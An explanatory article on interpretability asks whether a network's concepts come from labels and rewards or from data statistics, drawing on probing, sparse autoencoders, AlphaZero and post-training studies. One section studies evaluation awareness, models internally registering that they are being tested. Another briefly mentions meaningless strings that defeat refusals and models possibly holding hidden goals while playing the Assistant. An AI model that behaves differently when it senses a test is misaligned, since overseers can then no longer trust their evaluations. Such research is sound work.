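# How to tell whether a model's concept came from supervision or from its data

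## What the question asks and how an experiment can answer it

Neural networks develop internal patterns of activity that match recognisable properties of their inputs, such as stripes in a photograph, the past tense in a sentence, or flattery of the user in a draft reply. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of these networks, has catalogued many such properties. A further question is why a network came to track a given property. Labels or rewards may have taught it to, or the regularities of the data may have been enough, in which case the network would have come to track the property whatever it was rewarded for.

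Consider a network trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It learns from sentence pairs labeled by people. After training, a researcher freezes the network, gives it new sentences, and trains a small classifier to predict from the network's internal activity whether the main verb is in the past tense. The classifier does well, which might mean that learning to judge inferences taught the network about tense. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this explanation in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using training data in which tense could not help with the inference task.

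The verdicts could have taught the network about tense, because tense affects inference: "She lives in Oslo" does not follow from "She lived in Oslo". But the verdicts don't label tense, and the information could have come from elsewhere. Past-tense verbs often appear near words like "yesterday", and a network can learn that pattern without any verdicts. If the network started from word vectors learned earlier on a large body of text, it may have inherited tense from them. Even a network with random weights produces different activity for different words, which may preserve some trace of tense. The second classifier was also trained on labelled examples of tense, so it may have learned the distinction from those examples instead of finding it in the network.

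### Reading a network's activity

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's *activations*. Researchers can describe activations geometrically because a list of *d* numbers marks a point in *d*-dimensional space. Here, a *concept* is a property of inputs, such as "striped" or "past tense", that someone can read from a model's activations. A *representation* is the pattern of activity a model uses to encode something. A *direction* is a vector in activation space that corresponds to a concept. For example, past-tense sentences generally lie further along the "past tense" direction than present-tense sentences do.

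Definitions of "concept" and "feature" vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as any reusable unit of information, including units people have no word for. It reserves "feature" for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and affects what the model does. For questions about origins, it is more convenient to require only that a concept be readable from the model's activations, because this leaves open whether the model acts on it.

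A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, W can be a single row, which is a direction in activation space. In *steering*, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations, giving h + αv, and observes how the output changes. A common choice for v is the mean activation over examples that have the concept minus the mean over examples that lack it.

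Probing and steering require a researcher to choose a concept first, but a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. This separate network learns to approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and nearly all entries of z are zero. The standard version is trained to minimize reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*, and researchers usually name a latent after looking at the inputs that activate it most. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once so that researchers can compare their dictionaries.

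### Signals that train a network

*Supervision* is any training signal beyond the raw data, such as human labels, rewards, preference judgements or fine-tuning examples. *Data statistics* are the regularities in the inputs, regardless of any labels or rewards attached to them. *Self-supervised training* computes its targets from the inputs. *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), a review, divides these methods into self-predictive learning, in which the network fills in a missing or corrupted part of the input, and contrastive learning, in which it learns to match altered views of the same input, such as two crops of one photograph.

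Next-word prediction is also self-supervised, although it looks like ordinary supervised learning, with an input (the words so far), a correct answer (the next word) and a penalty for error. For a text x₀ … xₘ, the loss in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) comes to the sum of −log Pr(xᵢ₊₁ | x₀ … xᵢ) over all positions. The answers come from the text itself, shifted by one word, rather than from annotators. A researcher therefore cannot change the next words without changing the text, whereas they could shuffle the labels on a set of photographs and leave the photographs alone.

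The boundary between supervision and data is unclear when the data already contains what are, in effect, human annotations. For example, the same review classifies matching images with their captions as self-supervised, even though people usually wrote the captions.

Large language models go through both sorts of training. *Pretraining* on next-word prediction yields a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. Developers often add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a test, such as correct solutions to a problem.

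### Four sources and two subtractions

As in the tense case, an apparent concept can come from supervision, data statistics, the architecture together with its initial weights, the measuring tool, or several of these at once.

The effects of the architecture and the probe are easy to underrate. To check the architecture, researchers take an *untrained baseline*, the same measurement made on a network with random initial weights. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) could read one simple property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. To check the probe, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a task with random answers, which only the probe itself could learn.

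"What put it there?" then becomes a question about what would have happened otherwise. Let m(X, Y) be the measured strength of the concept, in the loose sense of whatever score the experimenter has chosen, after training on inputs X with signal Y. Let Y′ be a signal that carries no information about the concept. Write m(X, ∅) for the score after label-free training on the same inputs, and m₀ for the score in the untrained network. Then:

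supervision effect = m(X, Y) − m(X, Y′)

data effect = m(X, ∅) − m₀

Everything else has to stay the same across each subtraction, which is hard to arrange. In *Fast Concept Mapping*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) trained three networks on views of a simulated maze, using the same encoder (two convolutional and two dense layers, ending in 256 numbers), optimiser and batch size. One network learned to classify objects from labels. Another, an autoencoder, learned to compress and reconstruct each picture. The third controlled an agent in the maze and was trained with a curiosity reward, computed from prediction errors without a person or game score. The training data also differed between the networks, although only the kind of learning was supposed to. The agent's actions determined what it saw next, whereas the other two networks received frames that a trained agent had collected, in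 random order.

Nor do the two effects have to add up to the whole rise from the untrained network to the fully trained one. A little rearranging gives:

m(X, Y) − m₀ = supervision effect + data effect − [m(X, ∅) − m(X, Y′)]

The bracketed term is zero only if label-free training and training on uninformative labels give the concept the same score. If label-free training gives a higher score, informative labels and label-free learning can each supply some of the same improvement, so adding the two effects counts it twice. If training on uninformative labels gives a higher score, the sum of the two effects is less than the total.

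The effect of the labels can also depend on the inputs they are paired with. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. The networks came to represent mainly colour, and in some layers of one network shape was less readable after training than before. When only shape predicted the label, training made shape more readable. In such a case we can't say what fraction of the concept is due to the labels and what fraction to the data, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

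### Five networks

Suppose someone wants to know why an image network represents "striped". Five networks share the same architecture and starting weights. Four of them train on the same animal photographs, half of which show striped animals. The accuracies below are invented. A probe that guessed at random would score 50%.

| Network | Training signal | Probe accuracy for "striped" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
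| Untrained | None | 62% |
| Shuffled labels | The striped/unstriped labels, reassigned at random among the photographs | 65% |
| Self-supervised | Matching two crops of the same photograph | 81% |
| Irrelevant labels | Indoors or outdoors, with stripes equally common in both | 73% |
| True labels | Striped or unstriped | 93% |

The untrained network scores 12 points above guessing, and no training signal can explain that. Either random weights preserve some information about stripes, or the probe has learned something by itself. A control task for the probe would help distinguish these explanations.

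Self-supervised training adds 19 points to the untrained network's score. This gain is the data effect. It supports the claim that, with this architecture and training task, the photographs are enough for a network to learn a good part of the concept. It does not show that the network trained with true labels learned the concept in the same way.

The supervision effect can be measured against either shuffled or irrelevant labels, since neither contains information about stripes. The effect is 28 points against shuffled labels and 20 against irrelevant ones. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them, whereas indoor and outdoor scenes look different, and a network that learns to tell them apart may become sensitive to edges and textures that also help with stripes. The 28 points therefore include the benefit of having something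 learnable to do, so the 20-point figure is a better measure of whether the information about stripes in the labels mattered. Photographs labelled as indoor or outdoor form a *control dataset*, which is training data arranged so that the concept under study does not help predict the labels.

The 12-point gap between the true-label and self-supervised scores is a less reliable measure of what the labels contributed, because the two networks differ in their whole training task and a better label-free method might close the gap.

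The data effect of 19 points and the supervision effect of 28 add up to 47, but the rise from the untrained network to the one trained on true labels is only 31, so 16 points are counted twice. Those 16 points are the gap between self-supervised training and training on shuffled labels. In practice, each figure should be an average over several random starts, because a difference of a few points could otherwise be luck.

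Hermann and Lampinen ran a similar comparison, though without all five conditions. They used two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. Before any training, a linear probe could identify all three properties with above-chance accuracy, and it identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training a network to classify one property made the probe more accurate on that property, unless its accuracy was already at ceiling. The probe became less accurate on properties irrelevant to the labels than it had been in the untrained network, but it stayed above chance.

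Irrelevant labels help in my invented table, but they hurt in these experiments. When the irrelevant labels used as a control hurt, part of the measured supervision effect comes from that suppression, and detecting it requires an untrained baseline.

### Present, strong, easy to read, in use

The score m can be a probe's accuracy, a share of activity or a change in behaviour, and these bear on different claims.

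Calling a concept *present* means only that someone can read it from the activations better than the baselines allow. This is a weak claim, because the pixels of a photograph already contain enough information to tell whether the animal is striped. In the widest sense, then, the concept is present before a network processes the picture.

*Strength*, in the narrower sense, is the share of the activity that the concept accounts for. Lampinen and colleagues measure it by predicting the activations from the concept, the reverse of what a probe does, and taking the proportion of variance explained, R². In one experiment they trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits to report an easy property, the value of a single digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits is odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings, yet the easy property dominated the layer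 just before the output. In an example from *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), it explained over 50% of the variance there, and the hard property only around 5%. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Both properties had accurate labels and fed directly into an output, so a difference in strength need not reflect a difference in supervision.

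A concept's *format* determines how much work it takes to extract. A linear probe may be enough for one network, while another requires a probe with hidden layers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this by scoring a probe on its complexity as well as its accuracy. Simple features can be easy to extract even when the concept that combines them is not. In another experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, also on binary digits, probes recovered single digits with around 80% accuracy even when the property that combined several of them did not help predict the label. The probes reliably recovered such a property only when the network relied on it.

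An experimenter has to intervene, by steering or deletion, to establish *use*, the claim that the concept affects what the network does. An ordinary probe cannot establish this. To delete a direction w, the experimenter replaces h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w and checks whether performance drops. A drop is evidence that the network depended on something along w, though the deletion may have damaged other concepts too. If performance doesn't drop, the network may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution.

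The choice of measurement can reverse the conclusion about where a concept came from. Laubrock tested language models on whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes could detect whether a statement was true with accuracy at or near ceiling in every model, including the base models, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training had almost nothing left to add to probe accuracy, but it made a large difference to the answers by repairing those failures.

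## The view that labels and rewards create concepts

The most direct explanation of a network's concepts is the task it was trained on. Training adjusts weights to reduce error on that task, so the network should develop the concepts the task requires, and nothing pushes it to develop others. Labels or rewards define the task, so choosing them also determines which concepts the network learns.

Labels can produce a concept without naming it. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) point to a unit that detects table lamps in a network trained only to classify places. None of the labels was for lamps, but detecting a lamp helps to tell a living room from a coastline.

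### Counting concept detectors

Network Dissection is a method for counting the concepts that match single units. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer. It applies the same filter all over an image, which gives a map of where the unit is active. In an extended account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, proceed as follows:

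1. They assemble images annotated with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most annotations mark the exact pixels that a concept covers.
2. They run every image x through the network and record the activation map of each unit k.
3. For each unit they find the level of activity that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
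4. They enlarge each map to the size of the annotations and keep the region above that level, M(x).
5. They compare this region with the annotated region L(x) for every concept, using the ratio of intersection to union: IoU = Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|, where the sums run over images.
6. A unit counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit takes the one with the highest score.
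7. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, called *unique detectors*. Ten units that all detect dogs add one to the count.

The threshold in step 6 is lenient. Suppose a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, annotators have marked 4,000 pixels as lamp, and 400 pixels are in both regions. The IoU is 400/4,600, or about 9%, so the unit passes easily although most of what it highlights isn't lamp. Even so, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units pass in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, and that only about a quarter of the annotated concepts match any unit. Zhou and colleagues reply in part to the worry about the threshold that changing it alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which is what matters when comparing training signals.

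### Labelled and label-free networks in 2017

Zhou and colleagues used the count to compare supervised networks with 12 self-supervised ones. The self-supervised networks were trained without labels, on tasks that included solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, colouring in grey images, filling in missing regions, and predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. All but one of them used AlexNet or a closely related architecture.

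Among the AlexNet networks, the one trained on Places365, a set of 1.6 million photographs labelled with 365 kinds of scene, had the most unique detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The colourisation network had almost no colour detectors. The researchers inferred from this last result that "emergent units represent concepts required to solve a primary task". They explained exceptions in the same way, suggesting that the network that predicted sounds had some object detectors because it may have needed to recognise people and cars, which make noise.

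Retraining gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, whose labels name objects, and fine-tuned it on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 117 changed concept and 139 kept the same one. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as pastures.

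These comparisons change more than the labels, though. Fine-tuning on scenes added new photographs as well as new categories, and photographs of pastures contain more cows whether or not anyone labels the pastures. The self-supervised networks also learned from different material, some of it video. The colourisation result is especially hard to interpret because the network had to predict colour from grey images. It may have lacked colour detectors because its task did not require them, or because its inputs contained no colour to detect.

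The measure also depends on how a network arranges its information. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of a scene network, which preserves all the information in a layer but mixes the units together. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. A self-supervised network could therefore represent as many objects as a supervised one, in directions that don't line up with single units, and still score poorly. Zhou and colleagues have some evidence that the networks differed in more than how they arranged information. Linear classifiers recognised scenes and objects much better when trained on last-layer activity from supervised networks than from self-supervised ones. But the categories in those tests were similar to the ones the supervised networks had already learned.

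These results are for the label-free methods of 2017. *UniMoCo* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the dissection on newer contrastive networks, all trained on the same photographs but with labels for anywhere from 0% to 100% of them. It found no clear trend in the number of unique detectors as the share of labeled photographs increased.

### Chess without human games

Photographs and their labels both come from people, so an image network might acquire human concepts from either. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a system trained without human games or labels. AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead and choose a move. Training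 then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search and its forecast closer to the actual result. Apart from the rules, the results of its games are the only guidance it receives.

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to a chess position. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose hand-written evaluation includes mobility and king safety, and wrote 116 more for features such as forks and pins. They then trained linear probes on AlphaZero's activations for positions sampled from 100,000 human games, at each layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. A penalty kept most probe weights at zero, which made it harder for a probe to compute the concept on its own.

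Two probes served as controls. One received the raw encoding of the board instead of the activations, to show what the network's processing had added. The other was trained to predict random numbers. Because the positions stayed the same throughout, changes in a probe's accuracy during training had to come from changes in the network.

Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall evaluation. Their accuracy began to climb after about 16,000 of the million training steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards they explained more than 75% of the variance at the tenth layer. For many other concepts, accuracy began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, but they never learned to read some concepts, mostly about pawns. They could read simple piece counts from the raw board,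 so the model didn't need to learn those.

AlphaZero is close to an ideal case for the view that rewards create concepts. On this view, a player who can't judge king safety loses games, so a system rewarded for winning learned to judge it without anyone supplying the idea. The reward can apparently lead beyond human ideas too. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games. McGrath and colleagues are more cautious about their own result, noting that a probe detects a correlation and that the network may encode something that merely accompanies the human concept.

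### When the reward also chooses the data

AlphaZero trained on no human games, but its own play produced millions of positions, and these also had regularities. Every 1,000 training steps, a newer network took over generating the games. In 80% of games, a player resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less, so the network's predictions also affected which lost endgames remained in the data. The reward therefore shaped the network both as a training signal and by influencing which positions it later trained on.

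This breaks the subtraction that defines a supervision effect, which requires the inputs to stay the same. Let Y be the normal training signal and Y′ an uninformative one, in which coin flips decide the results and the search's preferences are shuffled. Write X(Y) for the positions that arise when the system trains on Y. Comparing a normal run with a coin-flip run gives:

m(X(Y), Y) − m(X(Y′), Y′) = [m(X(Y), Y) − m(X(Y), Y′)] + [m(X(Y), Y′) − m(X(Y′), Y′)]

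The first bracket is the effect of supervision, measured on a fixed set of positions. The second bracket is the benefit of seeing positions from well-played games, even when the signal attached to them is useless. Switching off the reward shows only the sum of these two effects.

An experimenter could separate the two by saving the games from a normal run and training fresh networks on them, one with the true signal and one with the shuffled signal. A third network could learn to fill in hidden pieces in the same positions, without either signal. Strong players tend to keep their kings behind a row of pawns, so this network might learn a good deal about king safety just from filling in the pieces. McGrath and colleagues did not run these comparisons, and their fixed set of human positions is not a substitute, because it holds the probe's inputs constant but not the network's training data.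 The same difficulty applies to Clay and colleagues' maze agent, which also chose what it saw.

Even a concept learned by the third network would depend partly on the reward, because the reward made the games worth learning from. It would be true to say that the data were enough for that network, but misleading to say so about AlphaZero.

### Evaluation awareness from stage to stage

In language models, the corresponding claim is that post-training creates the concepts an assistant needs. A plausible candidate for such a concept is *evaluation awareness*, a model's internal sign that it is being tested. Ordinary web text gives a model little reason to track whether it is being tested, whereas post-training consists largely of tasks with graded answers.

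Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this sign in six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an evaluator. They took the average difference in activations as the evaluation direction, then tested whether it separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen benchmark question scores as more test-like on this direction than a randomly chosen conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and every model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer.

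Random directions, tested as a control, scored about 0.5 at every layer. Their average would be 0.5 whatever the data, because reversing a direction turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative, since it means that an arbitrary direction rarely separates the two sets of prompts. The control doesn't show whether the evaluation direction tracks testing or some other difference between the sets, which also varied in topic, style and length. The matched pairs make another difference a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out.

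Heidari and colleagues used the Olmo 3 models, which have public checkpoints from each stage of training, to study when the direction appeared. They compared the base model with successive checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and training for reasoning, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. The base models already separated the prompts. Separation improved markedly after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. The direction also moved at that stage. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity with the later ones of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. The three later directions were nearly identical, with similarities of at least 0.998.

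Heidari and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning plays a critical role in shaping the representation, but they don't claim that it created the representation. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, so an angle of 44 degrees suggests that fine-tuning adjusted an existing direction.

The case for supervision is stronger for what models write. After fine-tuning, the share of answers with any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) identifies a likely cause in the training examples. On 6,735 safety prompts, 21% of the DeepSeek-R1 responses that the model learned to imitate voiced a suspicion of being tested, so the supervision contained the concept explicitly. Reinforcement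 learning later raised the rate again, by about half on average, but the responses it rewarded are not public, so nobody can check them in the same way.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. Within a model family, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07. Some of the gain from tuning may come from familiarity with how benchmarks look. When the researchers used prompts whose format didn't reveal their purpose, one instruction-tuned model's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and another's from 0.644 to 0.491.

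### What should happen without the signal

If labels and rewards create a concept, then removing them should leave the concept missing or much weaker. In the strict version of this view, training without labels and training on uninformative labels should both leave the score near that of an untrained network, so m(X, ∅) ≈ m(X, Y′) ≈ m₀. In a milder version, the score may rise somewhat above m₀ in these cases, but most of the gain should come from the signal in the labels or rewards. The Olmo base models are evidence against the strict version for evaluation awareness.

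Defenders could answer that predicting the next word is also a task, and that it may require a model to recognise tests. But self-supervised training always involves some task, so if any concept a model learns can be called necessary after the fact, the view no longer distinguishes supervision from data. To test the view, a researcher has to say in advance which tasks need the concept, and then choose a control task that doesn't. Scene labelling would be a poor control for the concept of a lamp, because recognising lamps can help a model label scenes.

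If labels and rewards create concepts, image networks trained without labels should have few object detectors, however good the training method. Units resembling grid cells, the brain cells that fire at regularly spaced locations, should also disappear from a navigation network when its training targets no longer require them. Some of the latents that a crosscoder finds in a chat model should have no counterpart in the base model.

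## The view that data create concepts and supervision selects among them

On one view, a model acquires most of its concepts by modelling its data, and supervision then strengthens some of them, weakens others, or connects them to new behaviour. The Olmo base models could tell test prompts from real conversations before post-training began, which is normal on this view but an awkward exception if labels and rewards create concepts.

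On this view, a model forms concepts because they help it predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks "What is 347 × 28?" and begins a worked solution. A model that had learned only which words tend to follow others would soon make mistakes, because continuing the solution requires some way to multiply. In another example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. A plausible continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, so a model that represents these things can predict the text better, even though nobody has labeled them.

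Post-training data are much narrower than pretraining data, and nearly all of them are dialogues between a user and an assistant. Training could fit the network to these dialogues by building new concepts or by changing how the network uses existing ones. Reusing existing concepts usually takes a smaller change to the weights. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones to many purposes.

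### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, propose a persona selection model. They argue that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In their account, post-training then refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. The answer in each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give it. They use this to explain why training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general.

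Their interpretability evidence is mostly about whether base and post-trained models share directions. They cite several studies in which a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model also worked on the post-trained version. One test replaces a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's next-word performance is preserved, where 0% corresponds to setting the activity to zero and 100% to leaving it unchanged. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, an open language model, an autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of performance, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. The base model's autoencoder explained less of the variance in the chat model's activity, 61% against 69%. Transfer failed for the first Gemma 2B model, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during chat training.

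The Mistral test used ordinary text, though, where a concept specific to refusing requests would rarely be active, so a dictionary could lack that concept and still score nearly 99%.

Marks and colleagues describe latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that activate on pretraining text in which people show those traits. Adding the corresponding directions to a model's activity makes the Assistant show the same traits. They also cite a direction that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. This direction exists in base models too, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

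Some behaviour fits the theory less well. Assistants have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one called 3 + 5 = 8 both incorrect and true in the same answer. Meaningless strings of text can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to faulty simulation of a character, much as a novelist who doesn't know chemistry may write an unconvincing chemist. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any failure to behave like a coherent character could count as faulty simulation.

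A coin-flip experiment is evidence against the strictest version of the theory, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide what the user assigned: an exercise about dice for heads, or a plan for poisoning a city's water for tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. On prompts like this, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even for text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to write.

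Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The network might be a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals, or it might have goals of its own and merely play the Assistant. They also consider a middle case, in which post-training teaches a simple mechanism for switching between characters to serve an aim that no single character has, such as keeping users engaged. They do not assume that post-training only draws out existing abilities. They cite evidence that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but also that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles gained an ability their base versions lacked. Much larger amounts of post-training might teach more from scratch.

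### Emotions before and after post-training

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, followed one family of concepts across post-training. They extracted a direction for each of 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. For every emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion.
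2. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story, starting from the 50th token (a word or piece of a word).
3. They averaged these results over the 1,200 stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions.
4. They removed the directions along which activity varied most in emotionally neutral text, since these probably reflected something other than emotion.

The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional words. Activity along the "terrified" vector in the later layers was higher when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg. Steering with the vectors also changed the model's behaviour. The researchers rated activities by how often the model chose them over others, using the Elo system from chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points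 on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the base model and the post-trained model. They measured activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before the answer begins. The two models' emotion profiles had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training raised activity for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered it for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The changes were similar on neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90.

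Selection predicts this pattern, in which familiar concepts become more or less active. But the correlation of 0.67 on challenging prompts means the base model's profile accounts for only about 45% of the variance in the finished model's profile. The method also assumes that each vector has the same meaning in both models. Sofroniew and colleagues point to other evidence that representations stay stable during post-training, but they didn't measure whether the emotion directions had moved. Extracting the vectors separately from the base model, as Heidari and colleagues did for evaluation awareness, would test this. Because the method starts from a list of human emotion words, it is also unlikely to find a concept that post-training created and people have no word for.

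### Early experiments on fine-tuning

Experimenters can more easily tell whether fine-tuning reuses a concept when they control the pretraining. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models on strings from an artificial grammar. In one condition, the models learned to count how often a letter occurred, and the letter was "a" in 99.9% of the examples and "b" in the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned them to count "b", using strings that always contained one more "b" than "a".

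A model could solve this task by learning to count "b", or by counting "a" and adding one. The models used the second method and failed on strings that broke the pattern. They also seemed to lose the ability to report the number of "a"s, but a linear probe could still read that number from their activations. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an older skill a *wrapper*.

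They ran a similar test on models that wrote simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the method used to suppress them. A control model whose pretraining data contained no twists reached 31%. After 3,000 steps, the control model reached 81%, while the others ranged from 75% to 94%. Models that had seen twists in pretraining learned to write them again faster, but fine-tuning could also teach twists to a model that had not.

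Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, 2024) studied a larger language model, Llama-7B, and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models had to recall which object was in one of seven boxes. If the text had said that the apple was in box F, for example, they should complete "Box F contains the" with "apple". The researchers searched the model's attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, for a *circuit*, a set of components that can do the task together.

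Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads that matched the accuracy of the whole base model, 66%. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the whole model's accuracy to 82%, although arithmetic has nothing to do with boxes. In the two arithmetic models, the same 72 heads alone scored 72% and 73%, while random sets of heads scored about zero. The heads also kept their roles: some passed on the position of the right object, and others used that position to fetch its name. When the researchers copied the outputs of the name-fetching heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B, the base model performed as well as the fine-tuned one.

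So fine-tuning had improved an existing method, but it had also spread it across more of the network. The circuits in the arithmetic models contained 175 heads, more than twice as many as the original circuit. The additional heads performed the same functions, which is stronger evidence that fine-tuning reused the method than that it reused the same components.

### An old direction with a new effect

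Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, often abandon one line of thought and try another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this backtracking in a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for reasoning. Another language model marked where backtracking occurred in 300 of the reasoning model's solutions. The researchers fed these solutions to both the base model and the reasoning model and recorded each model's activity 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. For each model, they computed a backtracking direction by subtracting the mean activity across the solutions from the mean activity at those points.

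Steering the reasoning model with the base model's direction made it backtrack about as effectively as steering it with its own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The effect on the reasoning model was clearly larger than the effect of several controls, including directions for other reasoning steps, though random noise also produced some extra backtracking. The base model's direction did not work simply by making the word "wait" more likely.

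This supports the idea that supervision redirects concepts, since fine-tuning connected a direction already in the base model to a new behaviour, but it is less clear what that direction represents. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so only about 55% of the squared length of one lies along the other. The direction was active in many places where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. The base model was also reading solutions written by the reasoning model, whose wording may signal that backtracking is coming. The experiment covers one reasoning model and identifies only part of what makes it backtrack.

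### When fine-tuning can't make up for pretraining

If fine-tuning mostly uses what a model learned in pretraining, some gaps in that learning should be hard to repair. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this with 278 small models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. The pretraining data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and never gave a city's coordinates. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On test questions that mixed cities from the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band.

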